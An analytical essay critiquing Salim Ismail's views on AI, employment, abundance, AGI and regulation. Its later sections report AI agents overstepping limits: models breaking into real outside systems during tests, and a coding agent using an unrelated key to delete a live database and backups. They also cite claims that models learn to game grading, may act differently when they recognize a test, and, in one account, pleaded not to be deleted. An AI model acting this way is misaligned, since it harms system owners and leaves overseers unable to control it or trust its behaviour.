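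Ismail's explanation is that companies added AI without reorganizing. He compares them to factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old drive shafts. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor and owners could rearrange the floor. In offices, he says, people now produce drafts and code faster than anyone can review them.

Research on programmers supports him. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Something after the coding stage was holding up releases, although weak demand for more software could also be part of the reason. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output. Proposed code changes per developer doubled,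 and the share later reversed didn't rise.

But Ismail could explain away any disappointing result by saying the company didn't reorganize. To support the theory, he needs examples of companies that reorganized and did better, and his are thin. He cites Block, the payments company, which cut about 4,000 jobs and much of its middle management in early 2026, but he gives no business results. He credits Klarna, a Swedish lender, with replacing 700 support workers with AI, but leaves out that it began hiring people for customer service again in 2025, after its chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had hurt quality.

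To his credit, he proposes a test. He writes that by 2028 one can compare companies that bought AI assistants for their existing departments with companies that built separate units at the edge, and "one of us is wrong." He weakens the test by adding that most edge units will fail and that the real danger is giving up too early. His comparison with electrification also fits poorly with his timetable, because factories took about 40 years to reorganize, while he gives marketing, software and consulting firms months.

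### The jobs forecast

In the Info-Tech interview, Ismail predicts that a typical company will need only 20 to 30% of its current workforce. He doesn't expect mass unemployment, "because we'll create five times more companies."

If there were five times as many companies, each with 20 to 30% of the staff, there would be 100 to 150% as many jobs as today. With only twice as many companies, employment would fall to 40 to 60% of today's level. The jobs forecast therefore depends on the fivefold increase, for which Ismail offers no source. If each company produced as much as a typical one does now, customers would also have to buy about five times as much. An economy growing at 3% a year would take 54 years to reach that level, and reaching it in ten would require growth of more than 17% a year.

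The new companies also have to be about as large as the old ones, but elsewhere in the interview Ismail predicts billion-dollar companies of five to ten people. Suppose there are 100 companies, and each company cuts its staff from 1,000 to 250. That leaves 25,000 of the original 100,000 jobs. Four hundred new companies of ten people would add 4,000, so there would be five times as many companies but 71% fewer jobs. Replacing all the lost jobs would take 7,500 new companies of that size.

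The manuscript is even gloomier. In it, the typical company of 2036 has 50 employees, down from 500, and does ten times as much work. Keeping everyone employed would require ten times as many such companies, and customers for 100 times the output.

He says the damage has already begun. He cites an estimate by David Shrier of Imperial College that the US is missing 19 million "phantom jobs", which would exist if employment had kept growing with the economy as it did in the past. That seems far too high. Only about seven million Americans were unemployed in 2025, so most of those jobs would have gone unfilled unless millions of people outside the workforce had wanted one. He also cites a narrower and more believable figure, a 13% fall since 2022 in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

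### Cash machines and robots

Ismail bases his case for optimism on history. His favourite example is the cash machine. He says people feared for bank tellers' jobs in the 1970s, but the cost of running a branch fell tenfold, banks opened ten times as many branches, and the number of tellers didn't change.

The last part is about right. The economist James Bessen found that the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly as cash machines spread, according to the Conversable Economist (2015), an economics blog. The tenfold changes are wrong. ATM Marketplace, a trade site, reports that the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Even if tellers had been a branch's only cost, having fewer of them would have cut that cost by about a third. The extra branches would have nearly made up for the smaller staffs,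 leaving about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches overall. Some of the new branches opened because governments were lifting limits on where banks could open them, not because of the machines.

Ismail's account also ends before the decline in bank branches and tellers. The number of US branches fell from 99,550 in 2009 to 79,186 in 2022, according to NBER's *Banks That Relied on Branches, Not Remote Depositors, Fared Better*. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of tellers at about 600,000 in 2010. By 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 350,000. Cash machines took over part of a teller's work and made branches cheaper to run, but online banking removed much of the reason to visit one.

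For banks, Ismail seems to expect AI to work like online banking. In the manuscript, an imaginary bank shrinks from 4,200 branches and 92,000 employees in 2024 to 180 branches and 11,000 employees in 2036. Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts much milder cuts of up to 200,000 jobs across all global banks within three to five years, according to Fortune's *Wall Street job losses may top 200,000 as AI replaces roles* (2025). Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, suspects that some companies blame AI for cutting people they should never have hired.

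For his other precedent, he says that South Korea, Sweden and Germany have the most robots and the lowest unemployment in the world. South Korea does have the most robots per factory worker, and its unemployment rate was just under 3% in 2025. Germany's was just under 4%, but Sweden's was close to 9%, among the highest in the European Union. The comparison couldn't show much anyway, because countries with ageing workforces tend to buy robots when workers are hard to find. Studies within countries are more useful, but their results differ. In the US, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that robots reduced employment in the areas that used them most. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs made up for the factory jobs lost.

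Ismail says that automation has created more work "100 times out of 100", and he doesn't accept that this time is different. Yet he opens the same interview by saying that a dozen technologies are doubling together for the first time in human history. Both claims can be true, but the second makes past automation a less reliable guide to the effects of AI. When machines took over manual work, people moved to work that machines couldn't do, much of it in offices. AI is now taking over office work, so the precedent holds only if there is another kind of work to move to.

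Ismail thinks people will pay for "that humanity". One of his examples is chess, which is more popular than ever even though computers beat everyone at it. But very few people make a living from playing it. He also says buyers prefer natural diamonds to perfect laboratory-grown ones, but in a 2024 survey by The Knot, a wedding site, more than half of American engagement rings had a laboratory-grown centre stone. Care, teaching and companionship are better candidates for paid human work, because one person can look after only so many others.

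### Abundance and what stays scarce

If Ismail is right about prices, losing a job would matter less. He expects solar power to become almost free, perhaps within two to four years. That would make it cheap to turn seawater into drinking water, and clean water would eliminate half of all infectious disease. With plenty of energy, countries would have less to fight over. People would also subscribe to many things they now buy, as they did with music when streaming replaced CDs.

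Each step is weaker than the one before. Solar power isn't free, because panels, batteries and power lines cost money. Electricity usually accounts for less than half the cost of desalination, so free power would leave most of that cost in place. Many of the people who lack clean water also live far from the sea. The World Health Organization attributes about 1.4 million deaths a year to unsafe water, sanitation and hygiene, which is closer to a tenth of deaths from infection than to half. Ismail says that "all the wars are being fought over oil", but Russia didn't invade Ukraine for oil, and he concedes that people will find other reasons to fight.

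Music is his best example, but it also shows the limits of abundance. For the price of one CD, a listener can now get a month's access to nearly everything ever recorded. But the average ticket price for a leading concert tour rose from about $26 in 1996 to more than $130 in 2024, while prices in general only doubled. A song can be copied for free, but stadium seats are limited, as are land in a popular city and nurses' time. Housing and care already take up much of a household's budget, so people could still struggle to pay for them even if energy and entertainment were almost free.

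Shared cars have a similar limit. Ismail says that private cars sit idle 94% of the time and that robotaxis will make transport 10 to 20 times more efficient. But people tend to travel at the same times. If 12% of cars are on the road at rush hour, a shared fleet could be at most about eight times smaller, even if no taxi drove empty.

### Universal basic income

Ismail expects a "very messy decade" before things settle. He supports a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, and thinks governments will eventually have no choice but to adopt one. He has little confidence that they will manage the change well.

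This seems inconsistent with his jobs forecast, since few people will need the payment if five times as many companies are hiring. It makes more sense as insurance in case the new companies form late or stay small. He gives no amount in the interview and doesn't say who would pay. At $1,000 a month, a payment to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly three fifths of what the federal government collected in 2025. Most of that revenue came from taxes on people's incomes and wages, so if jobs disappeared, the government would have to raise much more from company profits and from the owners of the machines.

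## What he says about AGI, AI risk and regulation

Ismail expects AI to do most office work, but he thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is meaningless. It usually refers to AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. "I call B.S. on the whole thing," he says of AGI. He worries more about governments than about machines.

### The Moonshots podcast

Many of his statements on these subjects come from Moonshots, where Diamandis discusses technology news with a regular panel. In 2026 its members were Ismail, the investor Dave Blundin and the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross, who often disagree. The episode titles can be bolder than anything Ismail says. Diamandis's *AGI Is Here You Just Don’t Realize It Yet* (2025) takes its title from the view of its guest, Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive. Ismail also has money at stake. A September episode description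 from Moonshots (2026) lists him as a partner in a venture fund named after his manuscript.

### The case against "AGI"

Ismail made an early version of his argument in February 2024. According to a written summary of Moonshots' *AI Deep Fakes, AGI, Sam Altman & the Latest in Tech*, he said that nobody can define intelligence or say what "overtaking" it would mean. He argued that IQ tests measure only two of about a dozen facets of intelligence. In the Info-Tech interview, he names the two as speed of thought and the ability to match concepts across frameworks, and says that a business leader also relies heavily on emotional intelligence.

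Ismail is unfair to IQ tests. The Wechsler test, the most widely used one for adults, also covers vocabulary, spatial reasoning and working memory. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, so a single score is fairly informative about a person. But an AI model can write a difficult proof and then misread a simple picture, so a single score is much less informative about it. His argument therefore works better for AI than for people.

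In Moonshots' *The 2026 Timeline*, recorded in January 2026, Ismail divided intelligence into five branches: finding patterns in data, the collective intelligence of groups, evolution, movement through the physical world, and consciousness. Most of today's AI belongs to the first. He concluded that AGI would be "a completely complementary form of intelligence to human intelligence." Borrowing an example from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, he said one AI could be an expert in art, marine biology and accounting, and find connections no human specialist would.

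That may well happen. But an AI can think quite differently from an accountant and still do the accountant's work, so "complementary" AI could replace workers too.

Ismail also complains that consciousness has no definition and no test. In the January episode, Diamandis read out a plea from the model Claude Opus 4.5 not to delete a file. Wissner-Gross took the plea seriously. Ismail called it simulation, not sentience, although he can hardly be sure of that if there is no test. He added that a complex enough machine might become conscious, and that treating AI systems as if they were conscious is "a great moral path."

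By April 2026 Ismail had counted 14 definitions of AGI, and was amazed that Silicon Valley had raised hundreds of billions of dollars for something nobody could identify, define or test. One of the 14 is Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the machine, the coffee and a mug. Ismail dismisses the test because machines can already make espresso, but that is much easier than what Wozniak's test requires.

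He is right that experts don't agree, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* confirms. But people can define the term and test for it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues did both in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They took a well-educated adult as the standard and split general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, general knowledge and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. The equal weights are debatable and the test leaves out physical skill, but others can check the scores.

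The vagueness of the term "AGI" matters when contracts or forecasts depend on it. In 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether it had. Forecasters may also be predicting different things when they use the term. Diamandis said in January that Elon Musk expected AGI in 2026, while Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought it was five or six years away.

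Forecasts of specific abilities don't depend on the word. METR's time horizons, for example, would be the same whatever anyone called the models. Ismail uses such measures too. He says doctors get a diagnosis right 74% of the time, doctors with AI 76% and AI alone 88%, and concludes that doctors should stop diagnosing. The figures resemble those from a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked from written cases. His conclusion goes too far, because in a written case somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts, but one can check it without defining intelligence.

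The same goes for the investors who amaze him. Anthropic's customers were paying for software that worked. Ismail reports in his manuscript that the company's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion in December 2024 to $44 billion in May 2026, at first because of coding agents.

### The singularity, and everything solved within months

Ismail is much less strict about the word "singularity". He says it has already started, and defines it as the point where every model you have of the future breaks. He was saying much the same in February 2024. Others have since made similar claims. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the world was evidently in the early stages of the singularity (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). He was introducing a lecture to economists and officials, and stressed foresight and restraint. A month later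 *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Silicon Valley's leaders thought AI was driving change faster than people could keep up.

Ismail's definition is vague, the same fault he finds in AGI, because he doesn't say how many models have to break or how badly. He also keeps making forecasts from doubling times, which are models too.

One of his forecasts is specific enough to check. In the Info-Tech interview, published in April 2026, he said that AI would soon "solve all mathematics", that materials science and physics would follow, and that nearly everything would be solved within months, not years. He called energy generation and climate change "done."

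Eight months later, the mathematical part looks much better than it would have in April. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. In November mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, and Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

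Solving "all mathematics" is still a long way off. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine. In October OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports that the company had given its model about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt, so the success rate was about 9%. That is impressive for one prompt, but it leaves more than 3,600 problems. Taken literally, the goal is also impossible, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided.

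The step from mathematics to everything else is weaker. The Navier–Stokes proof concerns an idealized fluid that can reach infinite speed, and it doesn't produce a better turbine. Solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025. If "solved" only means that a method is known, much of the climate problem was solved before the interview, since wind turbines, solar panels and batteries already existed. The remaining work is mostly building them and paying for them.

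Ismail acknowledges this when he talks about physical technology. In the same interview he says data centres in space are another five to seven years away. He thinks humanoid robots are much further off than Musk says, because of liability and because they can't yet handle some rare situations. In the 2025 episode with Gawdat he expected the wider transformation to take about ten years, and gave driverless cars as an example of how slowly a working technology spreads.

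### Failing institutions and ten dangerous years

Ismail worries about the "50 institutions by which we run the world", including courts, health care, intellectual property and government. He says they are dissolving because technology changes faster than they can. He quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson's remark that humanity has Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology.

His main example is democracy, which is slow because it has to persuade voters before it acts. He argues that as change speeds up, people turn to strong leaders who can decide quickly, and then depend on one person's whims. He expects about ten very dangerous years and says a bad transition could lead to several hundred years of dark ages.

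He calls the two possible outcomes "Star Trek" and "Mad Max". In the first, cheap energy and clever machines leave people little to fight over. In the second, people use better weapons to fight over scarce resources. He used to think the world would get one or the other, but now sees both at once, with Mad Max in Gaza and Ukraine and Star Trek in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. People decide what the machines do in both futures, and he doesn't include a third in which the machines decide for themselves.

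His remedy is smaller democracies, and eventually city states. He says that small countries handled the pandemic very well and all the big ones "failed miserably". But Japan, with about 125 million people, had one of the lowest death rates among rich countries, while Peru and Bulgaria, which are much smaller, had some of the highest in the world. The ability to act quickly didn't guarantee a good response either. China could lock down a city overnight, but it kept its zero-Covid policy until the end of 2022, long after most other countries had changed course.

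Ismail uses Montreal as his model of a city state. He asks why it would need Quebec if it had solar power, vertical farms and satellite internet. One reason is that Montreal gets most of its electricity from dams that belong to Quebec's public utility, some of them about 1,000 kilometres to the north.

### Fear of AI and loss of control

Ismail says very little about AI escaping human control. In the Info-Tech interview he mentions it only as a film plot, in which people end up as pets if they are lucky and food if they aren't. He doesn't mention extinction, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or a pause in development. The written summary of the Gawdat episode doesn't include any views from him on these subjects either, but it leaves out most of the 99-minute conversation.

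He comes closer in the January Moonshots episode, where he says that the ways AI can fail are "not hypothetical" and that computer security needs urgent attention. When Diamandis suggests training models to value truth, Ismail answers that somebody with bad intentions could build an open model and have it do as it's told. The danger he describes is a person misusing AI. Wissner-Gross makes the remarks about alignment in that episode, arguing that safety research always ends up making models more capable too.

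Ismail attributes public fear of AI to the amygdala, a part of the brain that scans for danger. He says people pay far more attention to threats than to good news because, ten thousand years ago, a person who ignored a noise in the bushes might die, while one who missed good news lost only a piece of fruit. Hollywood, he says, makes money from this. He says he would remove everyone's amygdala if he had a magic wand.

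People do pay more attention to bad news, and new machines do alarm them, but the origin of a fear doesn't show whether it is justified. People may have evolved to fear snakes, and some snakes are venomous. Ismail's own example supports caution. If running away takes a minute and staying near a lion would kill you, it makes sense to run even when 99 noises out of 100 are the wind. Neuroscientists have studied a woman, known as S.M., who lost her amygdala to a rare disease. She felt almost no fear, walked into situations that others would avoid, and had been threatened with a knife and with a gun. Hollywood has also portrayed technology hopefully, as in *Star Trek*.

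The theory also fits poorly with the concerns of people who work on AI every day. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at a lecture in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Forbes Australia, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Three years is one researcher's judgement, and others think the danger is much smaller. But an answer to Christiano has to address how training works, not how the amygdala does.

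Events in 2026 gave the worry some support. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. None of these incidents was close to a takeover. The models were attempting tasks people had set and continued when they should have stopped.

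### The controls in his manuscript

Ismail's best reply is in his own manuscript, where he is far less relaxed than on the podcast. He advises companies to treat agents as junior employees with bad memories and worse judgement. He says a company should make a named person responsible for each agent, give the agent access only to the systems it needs, test it continuously, log every decision and have switches that can stop the agents immediately.

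He takes his main warning from PocketOS, a software company. In April 2026 a coding agent there was trying to fix a login problem in a test system. It found an unrelated access key, used it on the live system, and deleted the main database and three months of backups in nine seconds. No manager could have reached a stop switch in time. A key that didn't permit deletion would have prevented the damage, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it easy to repair.

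On this view, what matters is what an agent can reach, and nobody needs to settle what it "wants". Limiting an agent's reach is sensible and would prevent many accidents. But people have to set the limits correctly, and in Anthropic's tests the limit was what failed. Relying on tests also means assuming that a model behaves the same way in use as in a test, but a model that can recognize a test might not.

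Ismail cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that agents will carry out 415 trillion tasks in 2030. Even if only one task in a billion went badly wrong, there would be 415,000 serious failures that year. His controls also protect only the companies that adopt them, and someone who wants to do harm with an open model won't adopt them.

### Regulation, case by case

Ismail takes no position on any particular AI law in the Info-Tech interview, so readers have to infer his view of regulation from his examples. In the first, he says people see a driverless car, imagine it killing somebody and want to ban it until it is safe, even though drunk drivers are killing people now.

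The injury figures support his view. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On these figures, a long ban would have caused many injuries. The figures are weaker evidence about deaths. American drivers kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so one would expect them to cause only about three deaths over that distance.

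On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The injury figures don't show that the state was wrong, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025 and most of its miles were on city streets. The ban still allowed Waymo's cars on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

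Ismail is delighted that when one robot learns something, all the others can learn it too. But the closure shows that cars with the same software can also make the same mistake. Regulators have good reason to act on such a fault before a company puts it into thousands of cars.

His second example is a permit for a wind turbine in Colorado. He says approval used to take two years because officials had to check flight paths, water mains and power lines. Then an applicant put everything on a digital map, and approval took 30 seconds. Ismail names neither the applicant nor the authority. The story can't be complete, because federal rules require at least 45 days' notice to the aviation regulator before anyone builds a structure more than 200 feet tall, which includes nearly every commercial turbine. But a map could do the first check in 30 seconds, which would be useful because it would apply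 the same rules faster.

Ismail once offered to tell a Republican leadership conference how to make government ten times cheaper. But pensions and interest on the debt alone take more than a third of the US federal budget, and software can't reduce either expense.

Ismail points to Dubai's free zones as a way to develop new rules, because companies there can try things without the usual restrictions and the government can adopt whatever works. He is applying to the state the advice he gives companies, which is to build at the edge. The approach suits a new kind of bank licence, because the zone can contain most of the harm if the experiment fails, but not the open model he worries about, which anyone in the world could download the same day.

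The February 2024 Moonshots episode cited another precedent, the 1975 Asilomar meeting in California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. It presented this as successful self-regulation, with no major biotech accident in 40 years. But the scientists had begun with a voluntary pause on the riskiest experiments, and a year after the meeting the US government made their advice a condition of research funding. The rules also covered only people willing to follow them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet weapons plant and killed more than 60 people.

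In the manuscript, Ismail backs a call for company boards to write their own rules for AI agents before regulators do. He calls this the "Sarbanes-Oxley moment" for AI, after the 2002 American accounting law that Congress passed because boards at companies such as Enron had failed to police themselves.
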